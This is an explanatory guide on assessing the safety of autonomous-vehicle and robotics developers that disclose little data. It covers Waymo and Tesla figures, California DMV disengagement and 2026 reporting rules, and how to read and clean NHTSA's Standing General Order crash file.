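# How to Judge the Safety of Self-Driving and Robotics Companies That Publish No Safety Data

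## Companies that publish no safety data, and who has to judge them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls a machine that acts in the physical world, such as a car, truck or robot. A failure can injure people who never chose to use the machine, so regulators, insurers and researchers want to know how often failures happen. The company usually has the best evidence, including how far its machines have travelled or how many hours they have worked, what went wrong, and how often a person had to step in. Some companies publish much of this. A company that publishes no safety data beyond what the law requires is a *silent developer*, and anyone outside the company who has to judge its safety is an *assessor*.

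The contrast between companies that publish safety data and those that don't is sharpest among robotaxis, or driverless taxis. Alphabet's Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It breaks the total down by city and publishes a downloadable list linking its crash figures to the reports it filed with the government. Other companies do not volunteer their driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund.

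No federal rule requires these companies to publish safety data. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required named companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order, but the order does not require them to report miles driven. Commenters raised this omission this year, and NHTSA declined to add mileage in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and argued that collecting mileage would change its focus and add paperwork. California has collected mileage from companies testing on its public roads. The AV Safety Data Act, a bill the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would require NHTSA to collect mileage nationally.

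### Levels, operating domains and exposure

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 2 system, such as General Motors' Super Cruise or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human supervises constantly. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS). They do all the driving within their set conditions, and no human has to watch the road. At Level 3, someone must still sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over when alerted. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and don't need anyone in that seat. Level 5 systems, which could drive anywhere in any conditions, do not exist yet.

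For an assessor, the important distinction is between Level 2 systems, which a human driver must supervise, and the rest. A Level 2 system's crash record reflects both the driver and the software, and it is hard to separate their effects. Alert drivers can prevent crashes that poor software would have caused, but drivers who trust decent software too much can stop paying attention. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising makes this likely. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is Level 2 despite its name, and also runs robotaxis with nobody supervising. The record of one is only indirect evidence about the safety of the other.

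A system's *operating domain* (the industry term is "operational design domain") is the set of places, speeds, weather conditions and times of day for which the developer designed it. A car's good performance on dry city streets at 30 miles an hour does not show that it is safe on freeways in the rain.

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, usually measured in miles driven or hours worked. It is the denominator of any accident rate, and without it a count of accidents is nearly impossible to interpret. By about August 2025, Tesla had filed 2,308 of the roughly 2,600 crash reports that carmakers had submitted for Level 2 systems. Tesla was also by far the dominant maker of such systems in the United States, as Newsday pointed out, so the count doesn't show whether its crash rate was better or worse than its rivals'.

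### From selective statistics to nothing at all

Tesla does publish safety statistics, but the way it chooses them is a problem. Its chief financial officer has reportedly called a car using FSD ten times safer than one with a human driving. In June the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released a letter, also signed by Senator Richard Blumenthal, that examined the method behind such figures and drew heavily on a Reuters investigation. Tesla compared crashes in its own fleet in which an airbag deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group that includes many milder collisions. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. And it attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before, while NHTSA's order uses thirty seconds. If the software steers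 a car into danger and the driver takes over ten seconds before the collision, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. The senators are hostile critics of the company, but these are choices of definition, and each one makes FSD look safer.

In July 2026, Tesla also said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles across six cities without a "notable" safety incident, Fox Business reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. "Notable" is Tesla's own word, and even on a strict definition the figure would be weak evidence of safety. Waymo puts the human benchmark in its cities at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and about a one-in-four chance of having none.

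Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, files the crash reports the law requires but does not disclose its mileage. IIHS researchers found ten Zoox crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were police-reportable, meaning serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police. Without the mileage, they could not calculate a crash rate, which would be fifty times higher if the cars had driven one million miles than if they had driven fifty million.

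A company that is generally open can also withhold one measure. Robotaxis rely on remote staff when the software cannot work out what to do. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often this happens, and all seven, including Waymo, refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Some developers disclose nothing, which makes them hard to name as examples. The General Order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, 106 as of May 2026, and only to crashes on publicly accessible roads. A developer that isn't on the list, or whose machines stay inside warehouses, can publish nothing and file nothing under the order.

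### Why companies keep quiet

A company that publishes no safety data may still have a good safety record, because publishing has drawbacks even for companies with good numbers. Companies argue that these drawbacks are substantial, and some of their arguments are right.

Trade secrecy is the reason Tesla gives most openly for withholding data. In a letter quoted in eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, the company told the senator that disclosing how often remote staff take control would "necessarily reveal highly sensitive trade secrets". It made a similar case in court in June 2025, when the Washington Post was suing NHTSA for crash details. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports Tesla's argument that rivals could use the data to analyse how well each version of the software works. The filing, which Electrek quoted, also predicted "financial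 and economic harm". The argument has some merit, because comparing crash figures across software versions would show a competitor which changes worked. It is much weaker for total mileage, which reveals little beyond the size of a fleet and which Waymo publishes city by city.

Fear of lawsuits is another plausible motive, though outsiders mostly have to infer it. Anything a company publishes about its own safety can be used as evidence in an injury case, and boasting can create more legal risk than saying nothing. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed its Autopilot system deceptively. The ruling concerned marketing, not crash statistics, but it would make a cautious lawyer wary of publishing either.

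Companies also worry, correctly, that outsiders will misread raw counts. Waymo points out that a growing fleet has more collisions in total even while its rate per mile falls. It also estimates that 41% of the collisions it reported to NHTSA changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour, which usually means dents and scratches. A headline that adds those to the injury crashes misleads readers.

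The law already makes many crash counts public, but readers can't interpret them without mileage, which is a reason for companies to publish more. In February, Fortune (2026) used 14 crashes involving Tesla's Austin robotaxis and an *estimated* 800,000 miles to calculate a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles. That was about four times the human rate on one benchmark (a minor collision every 229,000 miles) and about eight times on another (a crash every 500,000). Both multiples would halve if the cars had driven twice as far, an uncertainty Tesla could have removed by publishing the actual mileage.

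Silence on its own is weak evidence that a company's machines are dangerous. Waymo, for example, will not discuss how often its remote staff step in, yet its published injury-crash rate is 82% below its human benchmark. Silence mostly widens the range of how safe or dangerous the machines could be.

### No approval before sale

Unlike medicines, vehicles in the United States go on the road without an authority checking them first. Under this system, called *self-certification*, NHTSA writes the safety standards, the manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates afterwards if it has doubts. In September 2026, when Tesla's Cybercab was already in commercial service in Austin, the agency opened an inquiry into the basis on which the company had certified it. The Cybercab lacks the usual human controls, and the agency wants to know, among other things, whether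 Tesla simply decided that certain standards did not apply to such a car.

The standards also deal mainly with equipment. The ones NHTSA is now rewriting for automated vehicles cover things like brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. A valid certificate is therefore poor evidence of how well the software drives.

The European Union uses type approval instead. A manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national authority, which must examine and certify it before anyone can sell it. A European authority therefore starts with a technical file on the vehicle, whereas NHTSA has to request one.

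### What a regulator, an insurer and a researcher can see

NHTSA has to decide whether a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and so whether to press for a recall. State agencies may have to decide whether to grant a permit. Federal law lets NHTSA order any person to file reports or answer specific questions. During an investigation it does this through an *information request*, a legally binding list of questions. In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* after allegations that cars running FSD had broken traffic laws. Part of the request concerned how well the system detects signals, signs and lane markings. NHTSA can demand mileage in the same way, case by case.

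NHTSA often cannot share what it learns. Companies may mark some material as *confidential business information*, meaning that its release would harm them commercially, and NHTSA says the law forbids it to give such material to third parties, including state governments. A state official deciding on a permit may therefore know no more than the public, unless the state has its own authority to request the information.

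An insurer has to decide whether to cover the company, at what price and with which exclusions. It cannot compel the company to disclose anything, but it can refuse to quote until the company answers its questions, and it can write a policy that requires the company to report miles and incidents. After a year or two it also has its own claims to look at. Its leverage depends on how much the company needs that particular insurer, and is weaker if a competing insurer asks fewer questions or a parent company can afford to carry the losses itself.

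An independent researcher decides what to publish and how confidently to state it, working from public records such as the redacted federal crash file, police reports, court papers, and whatever companies release. IIHS was in this position when it calculated a crash rate for Waymo but could not calculate one for any other company. An independent researcher can show everyone the evidence, which NHTSA often cannot do.

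### Writing down the claim

The assessor should write down the claim they want to test before opening any of these records. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mistake as starting with whatever data exist and then asking what they might show. The advice is sound, but this is a position paper with no new measurements, so its value is as a checklist.

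The claim that a company's cars are safe can be tested only if it specifies the system and its software version, where it operates, which harm is at issue, and who or what the comparison is with. An example is *the current release of the company's driverless system, on surface streets in Austin, has fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving passenger cars on the same streets.* Changing any part can change the answer. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, but 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. IIHS, counting police-reportable crashes, found Waymo's rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. The software version is often the hardest part for an outsider to find out, and Tesla has gone to court to keep the versions in its crash reports from the public.

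The right claim also depends on who is judging the company. If NHTSA suspects that some software drives past stopped school buses, it needs neither mileage nor a human benchmark, because a few well-documented cases could establish the fault. An insurer cares about the likely cost of claims per vehicle per year. A researcher who wants to say that a system is "safer than a human driver" needs every part of the claim, including the mileage and the human benchmark.

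Lin and colleagues also describe four possible mismatches between a claim and the evidence for it. In a *construct mismatch*, the evidence measures something other than what is claimed. For example, a Waymo car once passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Most people would call that a safety failure, but an illegal pass without a collision doesn't add to a crash count. In an *exposure mismatch*, the denominator is missing, as with Tesla's 2,308 crash reports. In a *domain mismatch*, a record from one set of conditions is used to support a claim about another. Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways, for example, so the reductions it publishes don't show how its cars compare with human drivers there.

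The remaining one, *capture and governance mismatch*, is about the company's control over what gets recorded and who may see it. Tesla's automatic crash reporting receives nothing if a collision destroys the car's communications equipment, so some of the worst crashes are among the most likely to be missing from its data. In their table of remedies, Lin and colleagues want evaluators to address capture by documenting how events are logged and classified, and governance by specifying who has access to the data, who chooses the comparison, and how independent the evaluation is.

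When a company publishes no safety data, some of these mismatches are harder to fix than others. An assessor can often fix a mismatch of construct or domain alone by narrowing the claim to fit the evidence, for example from safety to crashes, or from all roads to surface streets. Missing exposure and selective recording are harder to fix because the company holds the necessary information. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence, since whoever has the best data tends to have the largest stake in the result. They recommend outside audits, independent replication and controlled access to company data. Even with these measures, an assessor can still depend partly on the company. IIHS classified Waymo's crashes itself, but it calculated crash rates using Waymo's own count of roughly 50 million driverless miles.

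## Test-driving records: California's disengagement reports and their replacement

California is the main exception to the shortage of mileage figures. From 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report how far the cars drove and how often a human had to take over. It published these reports each year, even for companies that volunteered no data themselves. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology that the American public could see. The DMV replaced the rule in April 2026, ending this long data series and starting several new ones that have little data so far.

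### What the old rule covered

The old section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a *disengagement* as a switch out of automated mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, it meant a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. Each permit holder filed an annual report covering December to November. For each disengagement, the report described the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the switch. It also gave the miles each car had driven in automated mode each month.

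Companies did not have to report disengagements on private roads, in other states, in simulation or in any system below Level 3, according to the California DMV's last annual release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They also did not have to report them in a service running under a *deployment permit*, which lets a company put its cars into public use instead of only testing them. Waymo's robotaxis therefore dropped out of the reports as they entered commercial service. A California State Assembly paper puts Waymo's driving under deployment permits at 61.5 million miles from 2023 onwards, more than six times the test miles that all companies reported in the last year of the old rule.

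That last year ran from December 2024 to November 2025. Test miles totaled over 9 million, about double the 4.5 million that the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports for the previous year. Most of the growth came from testing with nobody at the wheel, which rose from about 0.55 million miles to 4.19 million.

Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives figures from DMV data for three companies. Nuro, the least known of them, supplies the driving software for a robotaxi planned with Uber.

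| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three mileages add up to 4.7 million, roughly the 9 million minus the driverless miles, so they probably cover only testing with a safety driver. Zoox, which does not publish its mileage voluntarily, is listed here with more than a million miles. That figure can't be used to calculate a rate for all its crashes, though, because it leaves out driving in other states.

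### Why the rate does not rank companies

The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Judged by the last column, Zoox's software would be three times as good as Waymo's, and Waymo's thirty times as good as Nuro's. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that was also criticising an Uber ballot measure on liability, compared the figures this way to argue that Nuro was not ready. An invented example shows why such comparisons are unreliable.

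Suppose Firm A and Firm B each test identical software for 100,000 miles. Firm A drives on empty suburban roads, where the software gets into difficulty once every 5,000 miles, or 20 times. Its safety drivers are told to let the car recover without intervention where possible, and they take over in only 25% of these cases. Firm B drives downtown, where the software gets into difficulty once every 500 miles, or 200 times. Its drivers are cautious and take over in 80% of cases.

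- Firm A reports 5 disengagements: 100,000 ÷ 5 = 20,000 miles per disengagement.
- Firm B reports 160 disengagements: 100,000 ÷ 160 = 625 miles per disengagement.

Firm A looks 32 times better because of differences in roads (a factor of 10) and drivers (a factor of 3.2), not software. Firm B may be running the safer test programme, since its drivers step in sooner. Publishing a ranking would also give Firm B a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer.

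Nuro's software may well be worse than Waymo's, but a thirtyfold gap in this rate can't establish that. Readers also can't correct for the difference in roads, because companies gave the type of road for disengagements but not for miles. The file might show forty takeovers on city streets, for example, but not how far the cars had driven there. The rule also did not require companies to report their drivers' instructions.

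Chance is a smaller problem. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so its underlying figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement (a 95% interval, if the events are independent), but even the low end is double Waymo's figure.

Earlier disengagement figures have been a poor guide to what came next. For the year to November 2020, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise later lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. Waymo's figure was about a third lower in 2025 than in 2020, although in between the company had won approval to charge passengers for driverless rides. One likely explanation is that Waymo had moved its most familiar driving from testing into service, which left newer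 and harder driving in the test records.

Companies also counted different things as disengagements. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" for this reason, and The Robot Report noted that in the 2023 figures each company decided for itself what counted. Claims Journal reported that even the companies filing the reports had come to question their value. These are commentators' judgements, not audits, and readers cannot tell from the file how many takeovers a company left out.

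The California DMV's own account of the old rule makes the criticism more convincing. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 change describes the rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. A company that followed the department's description would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the text.

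### How Tesla stayed out of the file

Tesla logged no automated test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and has logged only 562 since 2016, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). But in July 2025 it started what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, in which human drivers use FSD, a Level 2 system. The reporting rule applied only to Level 3 and above, so Tesla did not have to report the service's miles or how often its drivers took over.

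Tesla's zero therefore doesn't show how well FSD drives. It does show that Tesla had logged no testing in California of a system it classed as Level 3 or above, even though Elon Musk had been saying for more than a year that a driverless service there was months away. Tesla held only the entry-level permit, which requires a safety driver, and a DMV spokesperson told Reuters that the company had not applied for any other.

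Staying at Level 2 puts a company at a disadvantage if it wants to go driverless in California. The 2026 rules require at least 100,000 test miles before an ordinary-sized car can enter driverless commercial service, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. Miles driven at Level 2 do not count toward that total. Tesla objected to the minimums while the rules were in draft and questioned the need for any testing on the state's roads.

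The new rules also make it less certain that a car labeled Level 2 will be treated as non-autonomous. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lets the department decide whether a car counts as autonomous using any relevant information, including demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage. The definition mentions cars "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above. Read literally, that might include a supervised system whose maker plans to remove the supervisor, but it is unclear whether the DMV will read it that way.

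### What companies have to report now

The new regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. They replaced the single annual report with several, and what a company files depends on its permit. Section 227.50 now covers hearings, so citations to it in older papers lead to the wrong rule. The schedule below comes from the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
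|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, if a person is on standby to take over |
| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

Companies must also send the state a copy of their federal crash reports for crashes in California.

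The mileage column matters most for judging a developer that publishes no safety data. California now requires any company running a commercial driverless service there to report how far its cars drive, which the old disengagement rule did not require.

The closest successor to the disengagement is a takeover after a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", the rules' term for a malfunction in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from driving reliably. A company reports a takeover, with its time, coordinates and cause, if the test driver acted because a sensor failed, but not if the driver was uneasy about children near the kerb.

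Cases in between are harder to classify. Suppose every component works as its engineers intended, but the software misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver brakes. The definition includes "degraded" performance, which might cover this, but the company makes the first decision about whether it was a malfunction. The new rule therefore narrows the category but still gives the company discretion over what goes in it. However, the company must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

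An *immobilisation* occurs when a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. The definition appears to exclude cars that start moving again on a remote assistant's advice, so these reports won't show how often robotaxis need that kind of help. Seven companies refused to give Senator Markey that figure.

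Hard braking has a numerical threshold, which leaves less room for interpretation. A company reports any braking by the software that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour) at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more. That deceleration is about half the acceleration of gravity, enough to throw passengers forward. The company also reports what the software identified as the reason for braking, or that it recognized no object. The rule applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more, so it excludes many city streets.

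Police notices are the only item here that originates outside the company. Since 1 July 2026, officers who see an automated car apparently break a traffic law have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*, which must include confirmation that the automation was on. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. If the officer did not stop the car, they also send a copy directly to the DMV, so it can check that the manufacturer forwarded the notice. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or hands it to company staff, and the DMV relies on the company to forward it. Officers don't have to issue notices, so a low count may only mean that few officers were watching.

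The DMV can also demand information about specific incidents, and a credible complaint or a publicly posted video is enough to start an inquiry. It can ask for footage, a list of all similar incidents, and the software version, which Tesla has fought to keep out of the public federal crash file. A company that does not answer risks losing its permit.

The rules also let the department restrict a company immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. Kelety reported on 17 November 2026, in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, that the DMV had used this ground against Waymo. The order followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If a deployed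 robotaxi drives through a construction zone without crashing or getting stuck, the incident would appear in the routine reports only if a police officer saw it and wrote a notice.

### The reasons for the change, and the objections

The DMV said it dropped disengagement reports because they gave no "meaningful safety insights". Takeovers made out of caution obscured the ones that mattered, and the department wanted to measure the system's reliability rather than the company's caution. The idea came at least partly from stakeholders, who had asked for the narrower measure to avoid "burdensome or resource intensive overreporting", according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* from December 2025.

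The DMV is right that the old count mixed precautionary takeovers with failures, but the precautionary ones also contained some information. A driver who repeatedly takes over near cyclists may have noticed a weakness that the company hasn't yet classed as a malfunction, and under the new rule those takeovers can go unreported. The DMV could have required companies to report both kinds and label them.

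Companies have objected that the rules require too much. Tesla complained of "overly burdensome reporting requirements" for crashes and system failures, and Inside Global Tech points out that the new duties overlap with the federal crash order. The overlap makes some extra work for companies, but it also protects the state's supply of data, because companies must keep filing crash reports in California on the June 2025 terms even if the federal government rescinds its order.

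In August the Teamsters (2026), the union that represents many truck drivers, announced a lawsuit asking a California court to order the repeal of the rules. The union objects to how the DMV came to allow tests of driverless heavy trucks, not to the reporting requirements, but the DMV adopted both in one package, so a broad ruling could undo the reporting requirements too.

The reporting provisions are in force for now. Crash reporting to the state began immediately, monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The DMV does not appear to have published any of the new data yet, but researchers can still request it. Companies must supply a redacted version of what they file, with a justification for each redaction, and California's Public Records Act may require the state to release it.

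### Using the old and new figures

Both sets of figures are most useful for following one company over time. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. At its 2024 rate, it would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, but it reported 244, far more than chance would explain. The cause could have been a change in the software, the vehicle, the roads or the instructions to drivers. An assessor should compare the causes and road types listed in the two years' reports, then ask Nuro what it did differently. If the roads, vehicles and instructions were the same, worse software is the most likely explanation.

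The new monthly reports should make this easier, because a jump will stand out within weeks. Coordinates will show whether failures cluster at one junction. A growing share of hard braking for "no recognized object" would suggest that the software is reacting to things that aren't there. Immobilisations per mile are a reasonable measure of how much a driverless fleet obstructs other traffic, and the DMV can calculate this rate now that companies report miles for deployed cars. Police notices are more useful as individual cases than as a rate, because their number depends on how many officers are looking, while a single notice backed by video can show that a fault exists.

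When a report is missing, the assessor should first check whether the company holds a permit. A company without one may simply be testing in another state, on private land or at Level 2. A permit holder has to file even when it has nothing to report. For 2023, eighteen permit holders reported no testing on public roads, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*. Another, Pegasus Technology Holdings, filed nothing, and the DMV moved to suspend its permit. Under the 2026 rules, a permit holder must likewise state that it had no failures, immobilisations or hard braking in a given month. A blank month is therefore a possible breach of the rules and should not be recorded as zero.

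The old counts of disengagements and the new counts of system failures aren't comparable. A company that reported 100 disengagements a year under the old rule, 10 of them after a malfunction, would report 10 under the new rule. That would look like a 90% improvement even if the car hadn't changed. The share of disengagements that follow a malfunction would differ from company to company, and outsiders don't know it for any of them, so they can't convert one series into the other.

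Readers can track test mileage across the old and new rules because both require companies to report the miles each car drove in automated mode. But the last annual release stops at the end of November 2025, and monthly reporting began in late August 2026. Unless the DMV collects the missing months some other way, the public record of testing in California will have a gap of almost nine months.

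## Federal crash reports: what must be filed and how to read the file

California's records cover only crashes in California. For crashes elsewhere in the United States, the main public source is a file that NHTSA compiles from reports under its Standing General Order and updates monthly. A company that publishes no safety data still appears in the file by name if NHTSA has put the company on its list and one of its cars has had a crash that the order covers. The file contains no mileage, so it can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate, but it does show what the cars hit, what hit them and how serious the injuries were.

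### Who files, and for which crashes

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies on its service list, which include carmakers, robotaxi and truck developers, and suppliers such as Nvidia. NHTSA expects to add about four companies a year to the 106 already listed. A listed company isn't necessarily testing anything. NHTSA has told a few that they need not file because they are doing nothing the order covers.

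The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that touches nothing can count as involved if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision. The company must report the crash only if the automation was engaged at some point between thirty seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that time also counts as engagement.

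What the company files, and when, depends on the severity of the crash and the level of automation.

| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a strike on a vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only damage, probably above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
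| Only damage, probably $1,000 or less, where the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Only damage, probably $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Vulnerable road users are people outside cars and trucks, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. An injury that doesn't send anyone to the hospital does not by itself trigger a report.

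The two columns differ a great deal. Suppose a car slides into a guardrail and breaks an axle, but the airbags don't deploy and nobody goes to hospital. A robotaxi operator would have five days to report the crash, while Tesla wouldn't have to report it at all if the car were a private Tesla running FSD. An assessor comparing a Level 2 system with an ADS should therefore count only the crashes in the first row.

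NHTSA added the $1,000 threshold in 2025 to filter out cases in which another driver bumps a stationary automated car. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, told NHTSA that a small collision can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car with automated-driving sensors. A company could therefore have to report a bump to a car with expensive laser sensors but not the same bump to a car with cheap cameras.

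Two other changes in 2025 affect searches for companies that publish no data. Listed companies used to file every month even when they had no crashes to report. Now a company with no crashes files nothing, so readers can't tell it from a company that ignores the order. Also, when several listed companies share responsibility for a car, usually only one now has to report the crash. A developer whose software runs in another firm's vehicles may have crashes on file under that firm's name, so the search should include its partners.

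### What counts as notice

The five-day deadline runs from the day the company receives *notice* of a crash, which may be long after the crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including vehicle data, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. An allegation is enough, and the deadline applies even if the company has not yet verified the facts.

But the definition does not require a company to look for crashes. A robotaxi operator will usually learn of them quickly because it runs the cars and receives their sensor data, whereas most Level 2 cars belong to private owners. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back little data may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts it, and that the owner may not mention that the automation was on. A manufacturer with better data will report more crashes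 because it knows about more of them. This and the size of Tesla's fleet are both reasons not to read much into its large share of the Level 2 reports.

Consumer Reports (2026) gave NHTSA an example from a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed those programmes to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when investigators contacted the company. If a manufacturer can take a month to learn of a death, it probably never learns of many crashes in which only an airbag deployed.

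Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to detect crashes to be required to find and report them. NHTSA replied that its definition already covers every source of information, not only vehicle data. That is true, but it doesn't address Consumer Reports' concern about information that a company could collect but doesn't.

In each report, the company states how it learned of the crash, which can help an assessor judge how complete its Level 2 record is. If a manufacturer learned of nearly all its reported crashes through complaints and lawsuits, its record probably omits many others, so a low total is weak evidence that its software is safe.

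### From 3,773 filings to 2,450 crashes

Counting rows in the file greatly overstates the number of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) combined the ADS files from before and after the 2025 amendment and cleaned them in five steps.

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All ADS filings, 2021 to August 2026 | 3,773 |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Remove reports that do not confirm the ADS was engaged | 3,253 |
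| Remove parking lots | 3,031 |
| Merge reports of the same crash | 2,668 |
| Remove cases where the narrative describes no crash, private property or a disengaged ADS | 2,450 |

The raw total is 54% higher than the final one. Most of the excess comes from updates to earlier reports and from crashes that two companies, such as Cruise and its owner General Motors, both reported. An update keeps its report number and gets a new version number, so older versions are easy to remove. Reports of the same crash can be merged using NHTSA's Same Incident ID field. NHTSA warns that this field can be wrong or blank when a vehicle's identification number is missing, but Jang found only five pairs of reports that should have been linked and weren't.

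An assessor who searches only the ADS file may miss some of a company's crashes. NHTSA says that companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as ADS, and ADS as Level 2, under earlier versions of the order. The agency publishes separate files for Level 2 crashes and for crashes where the type of system is unknown, and it keeps all data from before June 2025 in an archive.

How much to clean the data depends on the claim. Jang wanted to compare automated cars with human drivers in police-reported crashes, and parking-lot crashes don't help with that comparison. Someone looking for weaknesses in the software should keep them, because a car that reverses into a post in a parking lot may do the same on a street.

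The last step also affects companies unevenly because it relies on the narrative. It removed 8% of the remaining crashes, and Jang kept any record whose narrative was inconclusive. If a company withholds its narratives, nobody can remove its false alarms, so its crash total may be slightly too high.

### Driverless cars and tow trucks

Companies fill in two of the form's fields differently. The first is the type of driver or operator. For a car with nobody in control, Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered a code for a remote operator. Among the crashes from 2021 to 2024, Jang found 456 marked "None", and 455 of them were Waymo's. A researcher who used that filter to study driverless cars in general would get almost only Waymo crashes.

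Including the remote code adds 120 crashes, all from other companies, for a total of 576. But this wider definition may include crashes in which a remote operator was driving the car. Jang therefore ran the analysis both ways, which is sensible whenever the choice might change the conclusion.

The second is towing. Across all 2,450 crashes, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Jang attributes the difference to fleet operators sending a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, perhaps because a knock has put a sensor out of alignment. Damage is an unlikely explanation, because the automated car is more often the one standing still when the other vehicle hits it.

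How tows are counted greatly affects how serious the crashes look. If a crash counts as severe when it involves a tow, an airbag deployment or at least a minor visible injury, 1,052 of the 2,450 crashes are severe. If only tows of the other party's vehicle count, the number is 384. A tow also puts an ADS crash on the five-day schedule, so a five-day report may describe a car that was towed with only light damage. Injuries and airbag deployments are better signs of severity than tows.

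### Narratives in the company's own words

The company writes the narrative, which is the only part of the report that describes the crash as a sequence of events. A company could write that "contact occurred between the vehicle's mirror and a parked truck" where a bystander would say the car hit a truck.

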